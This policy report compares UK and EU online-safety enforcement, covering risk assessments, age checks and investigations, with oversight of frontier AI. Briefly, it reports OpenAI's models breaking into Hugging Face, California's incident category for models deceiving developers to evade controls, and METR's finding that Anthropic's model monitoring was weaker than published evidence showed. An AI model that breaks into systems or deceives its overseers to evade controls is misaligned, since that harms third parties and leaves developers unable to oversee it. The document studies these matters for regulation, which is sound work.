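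Ofcom also relies on other kinds of disclosure. Dawes and Grade (2025) told MPs in *Letter from Dame Melanie Dawes DCB, Chief Executive, and Lord Grade, Chair* that categorised services would have to publish annual safety data, which would let the public compare them. Ofcom has also persuaded some companies to tell it more than the law requires. According to Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online*, five of six large platforms agreed to notify it whenever they update their risk assessments. These notices help Ofcom, but people outside it learn nothing from them.

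### The Children's Commissioner and Ofcom

In 2026 Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, whose public office was created to promote and protect children's rights, asked Ofcom to let her read the platforms' risk assessments. Ofcom refused.

By then Ofcom held the first year's records and had formally demanded more than 70 others, according to its *Enforcement programme to monitor if services are meeting their children’s risk assessment* (2025).

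De Souza made the dispute public on 1 September, at the opening session of a House of Lords inquiry into the Act. A peer asked whether the Act had improved the design of online services or merely suppressed harmful content. "We do not know," she replied (Communications and Digital Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Without the risk assessments, she asked, "how on earth can we judge the efficacy of the Act?" She said that she planned to use her statutory powers to obtain them, that Ofcom had said it would try to stop her, and that she wanted the peers' help. *UK’s Ofcom faces info demand; Children’s Commissioner criticizes impact of OSA* (Howse, 2026) reported the planned demand the same day.

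Her statutory powers are limited. Under the Children Act 2004, public bodies must give her information she reasonably requests, but only if they could lawfully disclose it to her anyway. Bassill notes in *The unmarkable exam* that section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 generally forbids Ofcom to disclose what it has obtained about a particular business while that business is trading. An official who breaks this rule can be imprisoned for up to two years.

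Section 393 has exceptions, including one for disclosures that help Ofcom carry out its functions. De Souza has a reasonable argument that this exception applies, because Ofcom must consult her when it writes its codes, and she could give better advice if she knew which risks the companies had identified and which they had missed. But the exception may not require Ofcom to disclose anything, even if it permits disclosure, and Ofcom could answer that it can consult her well enough without the documents.

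No outcome appears to be public. The inquiry's publications page, UK Parliament's *The Online Safety Act*, lists a 6 October letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to the committee. In mid-November the committee was still publishing evidence and had not yet published a report.

Ofcom has two reasons to keep the records private. A detailed assessment could show offenders which accounts a platform fails to detect, and companies may write more frankly if they expect confidentiality. Neither reason justifies withholding the records from a public official who could read them in confidence. Meta and TikTok already publish edited versions of their EU assessments, so it is hard to believe that every page of a UK record is too sensitive to release.

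### Reports by a skilled person

Ofcom can commission its own expert instead of depending on an auditor the company has chosen. Section 104 of the OSA lets it require a report from a "skilled person", meaning anyone Ofcom considers to have the necessary skills. It can do this to investigate a possible breach, or to understand the risk of one and how to reduce it.

Ofcom either appoints the expert itself or orders the company to appoint someone Ofcom has named or approved. Ofcom decides what the report must cover. The company and its staff must assist the expert, and the company pays. British financial regulators have long had a similar power over banks.

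In both systems the company pays for the work, but in the UK the regulator controls who does it and which questions they answer. Experts who want more of this work therefore need to impress Ofcom. The drawback is that Ofcom must first decide that a company deserves attention, whereas the EU requires an annual audit of every very large service. A regulator with few companies to supervise could combine the two by choosing a firm to audit each company every year.

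### Outside evaluation of frontier models

The safety chapter of the EU's AI code requires a developer to have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests. The developer can skip this step if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early and found no suitable evaluators, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

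The code also covers the period after release. Signatories commit to giving a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with minimal safeguards. They promise not to take legal action against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the agreed rules. This access can be more useful than the data a platform hands over, because evaluators can run new experiments on the model.

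Under the code, developers choose their own evaluators, as platforms choose their auditors. The AI Office has a stronger power under Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access through technical interfaces or to the source code. This is the nearest EU equivalent of a skilled person's report. The Commission may use this power when a developer's answers are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel.

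American law has been slow to require audits of AI developers. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required annual outside audits for developers of the largest models. Its successor, SB 53, only requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. Illinois does require annual audits, but they do not start until 2028.

The six companies that accepted the White House's timetable (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are to hire outside auditors sooner, by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. This need not matter much if the auditors wait for the standards before they start work. If they start earlier, the scope of the audits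 will depend on contracts that the companies negotiate. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that disliked the result could also replace its auditor or leave the scheme.

### METR's review of Anthropic

The best recent example of outside scrutiny, a review by METR, did not come from any of these laws. The review, published on 20 October 2026, covered the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from such misalignment was low as of July 2026.

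METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good aims. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report, and these led METR to conclude that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is worrying even if Anthropic acted in good faith, because a company can sensibly withhold details of how its monitoring fails.

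METR's review covered only one section of one report, and it was possible only because Anthropic cooperated. Still, it gave readers more information than a DSA audit opinion does, because METR stated its conclusion, what the conclusion depended on and how confident it was. A one-word "positive" would not have shown readers that the reassurance depended on the models' capabilities being weak and would no longer hold as the models improved.

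### What an auditor can certify without a standard

Accountants can certify a company's accounts because their profession has agreed rules on what counts as revenue or debt. Frontier AI has no such rules for acceptable risk, but auditors can still do useful work if they are careful about what they claim.

An audit by a security firm can certify facts such as who has access to a model's weights, whether the logs are complete and whether a supposedly isolated test environment is cut off from the internet. After the break-ins of 2026, an audit would be worth paying for even if it checked only that isolation.

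An auditor can also certify that a developer followed its own safety framework by running the promised tests before release, sending the results to the right people, and applying the promised safeguards to any model that crossed a threshold. This matters because a framework that nobody checks is easy to ignore under commercial pressure. But a company that promises little will pass easily, while a more ambitious rival may fail. Publishing both results without explanation would reward the company that promised less.

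No auditor can honestly certify that a model is safe enough, because that judgement depends on how much risk society should accept, which is a political choice, and on probabilities that nobody can calculate. An evaluator can at most give a reasoned opinion and state its uncertainties, as METR did. A law that requires a pass or fail on this question will encourage auditors to answer an easier question, such as whether the company has a risk committee.

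Regulators could narrow the gap before a complete standard exists. They could require every developer to run a few common tests and publish the results, so that auditors could judge a company against something other than its own framework. They could also require an audit whenever a developer releases a much more capable model, since an annual certificate may still be in force after the model it covers has been replaced. They could also choose the auditor, or at least approve the choice, as Ofcom can with a skilled person.

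### Reporting incidents

The frontier laws go further than platform law on incident reporting. The DSA requires hosting services to tell the police promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The OSA contains a duty to report child sexual abuse material to the National Crime Agency. Both duties concern crimes by users, and neither Act generally requires a company to tell its regulator when its own safety systems fail. A platform that accidentally switched off a filter for a week could therefore wait until it was asked before disclosing the failure.

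| Rules | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU AI code | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
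| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

The drawback of a short deadline is that a developer may know very little after three days. The EU code deals with this by asking for a brief first report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

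How a law defines a reportable incident matters more than its reporting deadline. SB 53 covers unauthorised access to model weights, or loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, there were no reports of injuries. Unless the models had also deceived OpenAI in that way, the company might have had no duty to report one of the most informative failures of the year. The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the case better, though the AI Act may not cover testing.

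A broader definition would capture more near misses. It could also bring in many trivial reports, but with only a dozen or so developers, officials should be able to manage them, and a regulator could ask for minor incidents in a quarterly list.

Most of these reports will stay private at first. California exempts them from its public records law, and from January 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies. This protects developers that report honestly, but it also keeps customers from learning which company had the problem.

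### When secrecy is justified

Some information about frontier models is more dangerous than anything in a platform's risk assessment. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen would tell readers how to do the same. The same risk applies, to a lesser degree, to details of unpatched ways around a model's safeguards, the precise defences around its weights, and the actions that a monitoring system fails to detect. Developers should keep such details out of public reports, and regulators that receive them need security good enough to protect them.

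The case for withholding the rest is much weaker. An attacker gains little from knowing which risks a company assessed, what threshold it set, who tested the model and for how long, or whether the evaluators disagreed with the company. Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, but companies can easily stretch the term to cover embarrassing results.

Under SB 53's sensible rule on redaction, a developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The public must still take the developer's word that the removed material does not alter the conclusion.

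An independent reader can solve much of that problem. METR read the withheld examples and, without publishing them, told the public that they made Anthropic's monitoring look worse. Frontier laws could routinely require someone outside the company to read the full report and state publicly whether the edited version is fair. Parliament could give the Children's Commissioner the same role for the platforms' assessments by adding her to the exceptions in section 393.

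## Age checks: how they work and what they changed

Services that allow pornography, or the other content that the OSA keeps from children of every age, must use "highly effective age assurance". This duty has applied to sites that publish their own pornography since January 2025, and to services where users post it since 25 July 2025. Anyone who visits a pornography site can see whether it asks for proof of age, whereas the public cannot read a UK platform's risk assessment.

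### The methods and their weaknesses

Ofcom lists seven methods that can meet the standard, and ticking a box to confirm that you are 18 is not one of them. Ofcom demanded information from 32 pornography, social media and dating services for its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), which the Act requires. Of these services, 91% offered facial age estimation and 84% offered photo ID matching, but only 6% offered a check through the user's bank.

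| Method | What it uses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID matching | An identity document, which software compares with a selfie | A child submits a fake or borrowed document; some adults have none |
| Facial age estimation | A selfie, from which software estimates age | The software misjudges people near 18 or accepts someone else's picture |
| Open banking | The bank's confirmation that its customer is an adult | Adults refuse to connect their bank to the check |
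| Credit card check | Card details, since UK lenders give credit cards only to adults | A child borrows a parent's card; many adults have none |
| Mobile network check | The operator's record of whether the phone's adult-content filter is off | A parent has turned off the filter on a child's phone |
| Email-based estimation | Records of where the owner has used an address, such as banks and utility companies | The address is new or belongs to a parent |
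| Digital identity wallet | A verified identity on the user's phone, which can share only the fact that they are over 18 | A child uses an adult's unlocked phone; adults give up during set-up |

Most services with face checks also test for "liveness", meaning signs that a real person is in front of the camera. These tests have had mixed success. The British and Irish Law Education Technology Association told Ofcom of reports that people had got past the checks on Reddit and Discord with images of a video game character. The simplest way to evade a face check is to have an older sibling take the selfie.

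Users care a good deal about convenience. Facial estimation made up 68% of completed checks on the pornography services in Ofcom's sample. Digital identity checks made up only 2%, although 12 of the 19 services offered them. One provider dropped them after a week because users were abandoning the long process.

### How a buffer age changes the result

Facial age estimation makes its most important mistakes with people close to 18. Ofcom therefore recommends setting a "challenge age" above 18, as shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. Anyone the software estimates to be below the challenge age must pass a second check by another method.

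Suppose, for illustration, that the software's age estimates follow a normal distribution centred on the person's true age, with a standard deviation of three years. The estimates are then off by about 2.4 years on average. The chance of passing is 1 − Φ((*T* − *a*)/3), where *a* is the person's true age, *T* is the buffer age they must appear to be, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a 17-year-old and a buffer age of 21, (21 − 17)/3 is about 1.33, so the chance of passing is about 9%.

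| Age the software must estimate | 16-year-olds who pass, per 1,000 | 17-year-olds who pass, per 1,000 | 20-year-olds sent to a second check, per 1,000 | 30-year-olds sent to a second check, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (no buffer) | 252 | 369 | 252 | 0 |
| 21 | 48 | 91 | 631 | 1 |
| 25 | 1 | 4 | 952 | 48 |

Raising the buffer age from 18 to 21 stops three-quarters of the 17-year-olds who would otherwise get through, but most 20-year-olds then face a second check. If one in ten of them cannot or will not complete it, the site turns away 63 of every 1,000 adults aged 20. With a buffer age of 25, it turns away 95.

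Allowing retries weakens an age check. With a buffer age of 21, a 16-year-old has about a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but about a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts if the errors are independent. Errors on the same face tend to repeat, so the real increase is probably smaller. Some services limit retries or make users wait between them.

Ofcom found that just under two-thirds of the services using facial age estimation applied a buffer, most often at 21. Four of the five social media services that put adult content behind an age check had no buffer. Under the assumptions above, leaving out the buffer would let through 37% of 17-year-olds instead of 9%.

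The same arithmetic will matter more if the government carries out its plan, announced in June 2026, to keep under-16s off certain social media services from spring 2027. A 16-year-old who looks 15 would need a second check, but could not use some of the best methods for adults, because 16-year-olds cannot have a credit card and may have no passport.

### Ofcom's four criteria

Choosing a method from Ofcom's list is not enough, because a service must also set it up well. Ofcom judges the whole process by four criteria:

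- **Technical accuracy:** the method determines age correctly in laboratory tests.
- **Robustness:** it also works in real use, including in poor light and when people try to cheat.
- **Reliability:** it gives reproducible results and draws on trustworthy evidence.
- **Fairness:** it avoids or minimises bias, for example between people with different skin tones.

Ofcom also asks services to consider whether the check is easy for everyone to use and whether people can reuse a result elsewhere. It sets no minimum score for any of the four criteria. This leaves room for better technology, but a service and Ofcom can disagree over whether a check with, say, a 5% error rate is "highly effective". Services could usually cite laboratory tests by their suppliers, but fewer could show Ofcom how well their checks worked in daily use.

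### The EU guidelines and app

The DSA does not explicitly require age checks, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain when platforms should use them to protect minors. The guidelines distinguish age verification, which relies on a document or a verified identity, from age estimation, which produces a probable age. They recommend verification for pornography and gambling, with estimation mainly as a stopgap. For a pornography site, a selfie check with a buffer age can therefore satisfy Ofcom, but the Commission would not normally prefer it.

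The guidelines' criteria resemble Ofcom's but add that a check should not intrude on privacy more than necessary. To show how this could work, the Commission published the design of an age-verification app on the same day:

1. The user proves their age once to an approved issuer, for example with a national electronic identity.
2. The issuer sends the phone a set of single-use proofs that reveal only that the user is over 18.
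3. When a site asks for proof of age, the app sends it one of these. The site does not learn the user's name, and the issuer does not learn which site the user visited.

Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain were the first countries to pilot the app, which follows the technical design of the EU's planned digital identity wallets. It protects privacy much better than uploading a passport to every site does. But like any digital wallet, it proves only that an adult once set up the phone. Low use of digital identity services in the UK suggests that many adults will choose a selfie check if sites offer one.

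### What changed on pornography sites

Ofcom published these figures on what happened after the UK duty began. They come from several sources, and Ofcom warns that none proves age checks caused a change.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed checks on 32 services | 3 million, January to June 2025 | 69 million, July to December 2025 | Company data |
| Top 100 pornography sites with checks | 41, August 2025 | 64, June 2026 | Traffic estimates and manual checks |
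| Daily UK users of VPN apps | 1.2 million, before 25 July 2025 | 2.2 million, by spring 2026 | Estimates by the data firm Similarweb |
| Children aged 11 to 17 who recalled seeing harmful content in the past four weeks | 70%, spring 2025 | 73%, late 2025 | Online surveys |
| Online 15- to 17-year-olds who visited a leading dating app | 12%, May 2025 | 12%, December 2025 | Tracked panels of 193 and 118 |

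By June 2026, the ten most popular pornography sites all had age checks. Of the top 100, ten blocked UK visitors and 26 showed pornography without a check. Around 90% of the sites that had the most traffic before the duty began adopted checks, compared with 25% or less of those that had the least.

The median cost of a check is about 6p, but losing visitors costs sites much more. Similarweb's estimates suggest that daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites had fallen by roughly a third by January 2026. Some of the missing visitors may have been using VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, and the data don't separate children from adults. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, 47% of adults said they had cut down on pornography.

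Others moved to sites that ignored the law. Ofcom tracked 17 sites without checks. Ten gained traffic, and one grew from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. The number of top 100 sites with checks began to fall after January 2026 as sites without them grew more popular. A site that complies can therefore lose customers to one that does not, which gives small operators a strong reason to wait to comply until Ofcom contacts them.

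Search engines make it easier to move to sites without age checks. In Ofcom's tests, a third of Google's first-page results for general pornography searches led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked UK visitors. Search engines have no duty to check ages, though they must minimise children's exposure to pornography. Google and Bing have agreed to look for solutions with Ofcom. Ranking these sites lower might reduce displacement more than another round of small fines would.

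VPN use rose sharply, but children probably account for only a small part of the increase. In September 2025 Baroness Kidron told the Lords that, according to Ofcom's research, only one in ten VPN users was a child (Parallel Parliament, *Online Safety Act 2023*, 2025). She thought some adults had turned to VPNs because they had reasonable doubts about the privacy of age checks. In Ofcom's March 2026 survey of 2,167 children, a quarter had used a VPN in the past six months, but only 5% had done so to reach content or features meant for older people. Children may be reluctant to admit this to a researcher, so 5% may be an underestimate.

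### What changed for children

The best evidence on younger children comes from software that recorded the browsing of 701 children aged 8 to 14, each for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. Ofcom reports that 8% of them visited a pornography site, the same share it had published before the checks began. But a child who saw only a demand for proof of age could still be counted as visiting. Half of those who visited one went only to sites with checks, and 87% of all visits lasted less than 30 seconds.

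Five children visited pornography sites both before and after the duty began, and their combined visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight. One 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub before the duty began and 25 sites afterwards, apparently looking for one that would let him in. Five children are far too few for a national estimate, but their records suggest that a check can reduce visits to one site while the child keeps looking elsewhere. About 4% of the whole panel visited a site where pornography was available without a check.

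De Souza, the Children's Commissioner, told the Lords inquiry at its September hearing that children think the Act has made "absolutely no difference" and that many had not heard of it. She said, according to the transcript published by UK Parliament, that she had received 625,000 responses to her latest survey and would publish the results in February, so nobody can yet check her summary of children's views against them. She was more positive about age checks and counted the broad agreement in favour of them among the Act's successes.

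Ofcom has modest evidence to the contrary. The share of 11- to 17-year-olds who said they had seen something inappropriate and upsetting fell from 29% to 24%, although the broader measure of harmful content barely changed. In a separate survey of children with social media profiles, 56% had noticed some change online since July 2025, but only 16% said they were seeing less upsetting or inappropriate material.

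De Souza and Ofcom could both be right. Children who never look for pornography sites are unlikely to notice age checks on them, and most children meet harmful content on the social media services they use every day. Four of the social media services in Ofcom's sample use age inference, which means guessing users' ages from their activity. Some of these services consistently classed fewer users as children than Ofcom estimated. Ofcom's estimates include people who are not logged in, which may explain part of the gap, but some services have probably missed a large number of children.

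### Data breaches and wrongly blocked adults

Many services told Ofcom that they delete data from age checks quickly. One pornography provider's supplier kept images for up to an hour, while one social media service kept data for up to 30 days. The best-known breach happened in 2025 at a customer service contractor for Discord, a chat platform. It may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, who had sent them to appeal against decisions about their age.

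The breach points to a conflict between appeals and privacy. Ofcom wants more services to offer appeals so that adults who are wrongly blocked can regain access, but an appeal often requires the identity document that the original check was designed to avoid. If a contractor then stores the user's passport, deleting the selfie from the first check does little to protect their privacy.

Nobody knows how many adults the checks wrongly refuse. Only six of the 32 services gave Ofcom figures on successful appeals. On average, 57.8% of people who completed a check got an adult result, but the others include children, adults below the buffer age and people who passed on a later attempt.

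Services can also put the wrong content behind a check. In August 2025 BBC Verify reported that X and Reddit had restricted posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, and that X had restricted a speech in Parliament. These cases do not show how common the problem is, but they are worrying for free expression because an adult who does not want to upload a selfie loses access to news.

### Enforcing the duty

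Ofcom opened investigations into the providers of dozens of adult sites within days of the July 2025 deadline (Ofcom, 2026). On 4 December 2025, it fined AVS Group, which runs 18 sites, £1 million for inadequate checks (Ofcom, 2025). By July 2026, it had opened 23 investigations covering 88 adult services, and 73% of these services had added checks or blocked UK users. When it opened cases against 20 more sites, Ofcom said it had chosen some targets because their traffic had risen sharply since the checks began. This is a sensible response to users moving to sites without checks, since it reduces what those sites gain by not complying.

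Ofcom opened an investigation into Xgroovy, a pornography site, on 10 September 2025 (Ofcom, 2025). On 4 September 2026 it fined the operator £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a formal request for information (Ofcom, 2026). MLex's *Porn site operator fined £730,000 by UK regulator over age checks* (2026) reports that the breach lasted from July to November 2025 and that the site later added checks and blocked UK addresses. Ofcom reported these changes when it announced the fine, so the investigation, or the prospect of a fine, seems to have changed the site's behaviour before it imposed the penalty.

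Ofcom has continued to fine smaller operators. Digital Policy Alert reports that on 27 November 2026 Ofcom fined the provider of Porntrex £285,000 and Cyberitic about £70,000 (*Office of Communications opened an investigation into Cyberitic LLC*). Some companies have not paid their fines.

The investigation into Pornhub is a harder test because the site does have age checks. Ofcom (2026) announced on 23 September that it was examining whether Aylo, which runs Pornhub, had complied with its duty to keep children out. In May, Aylo had introduced a system for some UK users that accepts signals from other companies, including Apple, that a person has passed an age check. InternetUA's *У Британії розпочали розслідування щодо Pornhub через перевірку віку* (2026) reports Ofcom's concern that Aylo may not have tested the system enough before launching it. Ofcom is not investigating how Apple checks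 ages, because Aylo remains responsible for its own site. Ofcom has not yet reached a provisional finding.

### Why this duty moved faster

Ofcom could establish most of the early breaches by opening a website and seeing whether it had an age check. It did not need a confidential risk assessment or an argument about whether the company had understood its own algorithm, and the company could not easily dispute the finding. To comply, companies could buy age checks from outside suppliers, as nearly all the pornography services in Ofcom's sample did.

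The general risk duties have none of these advantages. To enforce them, Ofcom must obtain a company's documents, decide whether the company's reasoning was good enough, and work out what a better assessment would have changed. This helps explain why Ofcom began its first investigation of Meta only in October 2026, though it had been investigating pornography sites since the previous summer.

Enforcement of age checks also slows down when the dispute is about how well the checks work. In July 2026 Ofcom began investigating the provider Bit Hive because one of its methods "may not be highly effective", GMX reports. That investigation requires evidence about error rates and testing, as the Pornhub case does. Ofcom was still discussing the weaknesses of age inference with social media companies a year after the duty began. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) states that social media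 companies have not properly enforced even their own minimum ages.

A visible requirement can also encourage a regulator to measure the wrong thing. The number of sites with age checks is easy to report, but some children move to another site. Ofcom deserves credit for publishing the tracking data and exposure surveys that show this, even though they make its results look less impressive.

### Age prediction in chatbots

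Chatbot developers face the same choice between asking users to prove their age and estimating it. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system uses signals such as account age and the times of day when the user is active. Users it classifies as under 18 get a more restricted version, and adults who are misclassified can correct this by verifying their age.

This is a form of age inference, so Ofcom's doubts about social media apply here too. The system has to observe a user's behaviour before it can estimate their age, and a distressed 14-year-old could have a dangerous conversation before it has observed enough. The UK's privacy regulator regards age inference as profiling, which does not meet the standard for highly effective checks, according to Biometric Update's *Social media companies have failed to enforce their minimum age requirements*.

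A chatbot could guess a user's age better than a video app could, because people tell it about their homework, their teachers and their parents. But a teacher who asks for help with a worksheet may look like a pupil, and better guesses require closer analysis of private conversations. The safest approach is to give every new user a restricted version until good evidence shows they are an adult. Ofcom expects social media services that use age inference to do something similar. This would irritate adults, but perhaps only slightly if the restrictions covered only sexual roleplay, self-harm and similar subjects.

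### Checking who may use dangerous capabilities

The closer parallel for frontier AI is a check on who may use a model's most dangerous abilities. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use the other version, Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Since April 2025, OpenAI has used identity checks, asking organisations for a government document before they can use some of its advanced models through its programming interface.

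An age check establishes one fact about each of millions of people, for a few pence per person. Vetting people for access to dangerous capabilities has to establish who each applicant is, why they need the model and whether they can keep their account secure. There are far fewer applicants, so a developer can afford to have staff review each one. This review is also necessary because a single mistake could be much more serious.

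If 10,000 organisations apply for access to a model that can find serious software flaws and ten intend harm, a process that catches 90% of the bad applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the good ones would admit one attacker and turn away about 200 legitimate organisations. A 10% miss rate might be tolerable for a pornography site's age check, but the model's developer must assume that someone harmful will get in, so it needs to monitor use after approval and be able to withdraw access quickly.

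A VPN defeats UK age checks because the legal duty applies only to UK users. A developer can vet applicants for Mythos everywhere, so an attacker would gain little from a false location. Borrowed identities are a more serious problem. A criminal could set up a plausible security firm or steal an approved firm's login, much as a teenager might use an older brother's face to pass an age check. An attacker might also skip the application and try to defeat the safeguards on Fable, the publicly available version of the same underlying model, so vetting for Mythos is only as useful as those safeguards.

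### Open-weight models and privacy

Displacement, where people switch to a service that doesn't vet them, is the biggest difficulty for vetted access. A teenager blocked from one pornography site can find a near-perfect substitute, and no regulator can close every alternative. Attackers have fewer substitutes for a leading AI model, as long as the freely available ones are weaker. The best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best closed models. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot vet them, monitor their use or withdraw access, and a skilled user can remove its safeguards.

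Vetting a closed model therefore protects people for a limited time, probably months, until similar abilities become freely available. That time can be very valuable in cybersecurity, where defenders with early access can find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. It is less valuable in biology, because a new vaccine or better hospital defences take much longer to prepare than a software patch. Lawmakers who want longer protection would have to consider restricting the release of the most dangerous open-weight models, which would also take useful tools away from independent researchers.

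Vetting users for access to dangerous capabilities puts fewer people's privacy at risk than age checks do, but the risk is harder to reduce. A good age check can delete the evidence as soon as the check is complete, whereas a developer that vets users needs to keep records so that it can investigate misuse. Those records may reveal which companies have unpatched flaws or what a laboratory is working on, and foreign intelligence services would want them. The Discord breach is a reason to keep such files away from ordinary customer service contractors.

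Vetting also gives the developer power over who can do research. A university team or a small security firm may look riskier than a large company only because it has less paperwork, and a refusal could set back legitimate defensive work. Regulators could require developers to publish their criteria, give reasons for refusals and offer an appeal to someone outside the team that made the decision.

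## Investigations, from first request to decision

A regulator can often get a company to change without opening a formal case. According to *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance*, Ofcom usually starts by contacting the company to explain the rules, sometimes in a warning letter, and may follow up with meetings. Formal investigations are for companies that do not respond, or for harm too serious to leave to persuasion. These investigations are slow; for example, the Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and issued its findings on scam advertisements 31 months later.

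### What the regulator has to show

| Stage | DSA | OSA |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The Commission states the legal basis and purpose; it needs no proof of a breach | Ofcom states what it needs and why; it needs no proof of a breach |
| Formal opening | The Commission suspects a breach | Ofcom decides after an initial assessment |
| Provisional finding | The Commission sets out its provisional view that the company broke the law | Ofcom has "reasonable grounds" to believe the company broke the law |
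| Reply | The company reads the file and answers in writing | The company responds to Ofcom's evidence |
| Outcome | The Commission finds a breach, accepts binding commitments or closes the case | Ofcom is satisfied that there was a breach, or closes the case |

Under the DSA, the Commission can make two kinds of request. It can fine a company for giving a false or misleading answer to a "simple" request, but not for ignoring one. If it makes the request by formal decision, it can also fine the company for not replying. Ofcom's formal requests are always binding.

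Companies sometimes fight even the first request for information. In February 2026 Ofcom told Meta, TikTok and X to hand over moderation data, including how many posts they had removed or restricted and how many users had seen harmful content. All three challenged the demand in the High Court, and X said that answering would cost it millions of pounds. The court dismissed the challenge on 30 October, eight months after Ofcom's demand, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026).

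The provisional finding is usually where a company first sees the full case against it. In the scam advertising case, the European Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services while Meta prepares its reply. Companies usually object to these findings. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that when the Commission criticised TikTok's infinite scroll in February 2026, TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to fight them by every available means. A regulator that expects this response has good reason to spend longer on its evidence.

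### How long cases take

The dates below come from the regulators' announcements. The durations run from the formal opening, so they leave out any earlier requests.

| Case | Opened | Step reached | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite, rewards for watching videos | April 2024 | Binding commitments, August 2024 | 3.5 |
| 4chan, ignored information request | June 2025 | Fine, October 2025 | 4 |
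| Temu, illegal products | October 2024 | Preliminary findings, July 2025 | 9 |
| Xgroovy, no age checks | September 2025 | Fine, September 2026 | 12 |
| AliExpress, several duties | March 2024 | Binding commitments, June 2025 | 15 |
| TikTok, advertising archive | February 2024 | Binding commitments, December 2025 | 22 |
| X, transparency and deceptive design | December 2023 | Fine, December 2025 | 24 |
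| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | 31 |
| TikTok, "rabbit holes" | February 2024 | Preliminary findings, November 2026 | 33 |

As with age checks, cases move faster when the regulator can see the breach for itself. For example, 4chan had not answered a letter, and in the Temu case the Commission ran a mystery shopping exercise to see what buyers would find. The slowest cases depend on whether a company understood a risk and did enough about it. A frontier AI developer's central duty is also to understand risks and do enough about them.

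A case can continue long after preliminary findings. In the X case, the Commission reached them in seven months and took another 17 to issue its decision. If the Meta case takes as long from here, the decision will come in about May 2028, four years after the case opened. The table leaves out cases that have produced nothing yet, so it makes both systems look somewhat quicker than they are.

### Commitments

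In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app let users earn points by watching videos and exchange the points for rewards such as vouchers. On 17 April the Commission demanded the risk assessment that TikTok should have carried out before the launch, and gave the company 24 hours to provide it. On 22 April it opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended the programme two days later. TikTok also promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that promise legally binding in August, 105 days after opening the case.

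The Commission can close a case by accepting a promise from the company, without proving that the company broke the law. If the company later breaks its promise, the Commission can fine it for that alone. TikTok Lite shows how quickly the threat of a case can change a service, but the programme was easy to give up because it was new and ran in only two countries. TikTok is unlikely to give up its main feed in two days, and the agreements with AliExpress and over TikTok's advertising archive took more than a year.

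A settlement also leaves other companies without a ruling on what the law requires. That is a real loss when the law is new, but probably worth accepting if the alternative is two more years of harm.

The OSA has no formal procedure for binding commitments, but Ofcom can negotiate promises and publish them. On 15 May 2026 X promised to review UK users' reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. The Next Web's *Musk’s X commits to UK regulator on hate speech* suggests the 85% target was chosen so that Ofcom could audit it. X also agreed to block UK access to accounts that users report for illegal terrorist content if it determines that a banned organisation runs them. Ofcom (2026) required X to provide performance data every quarter for a year.

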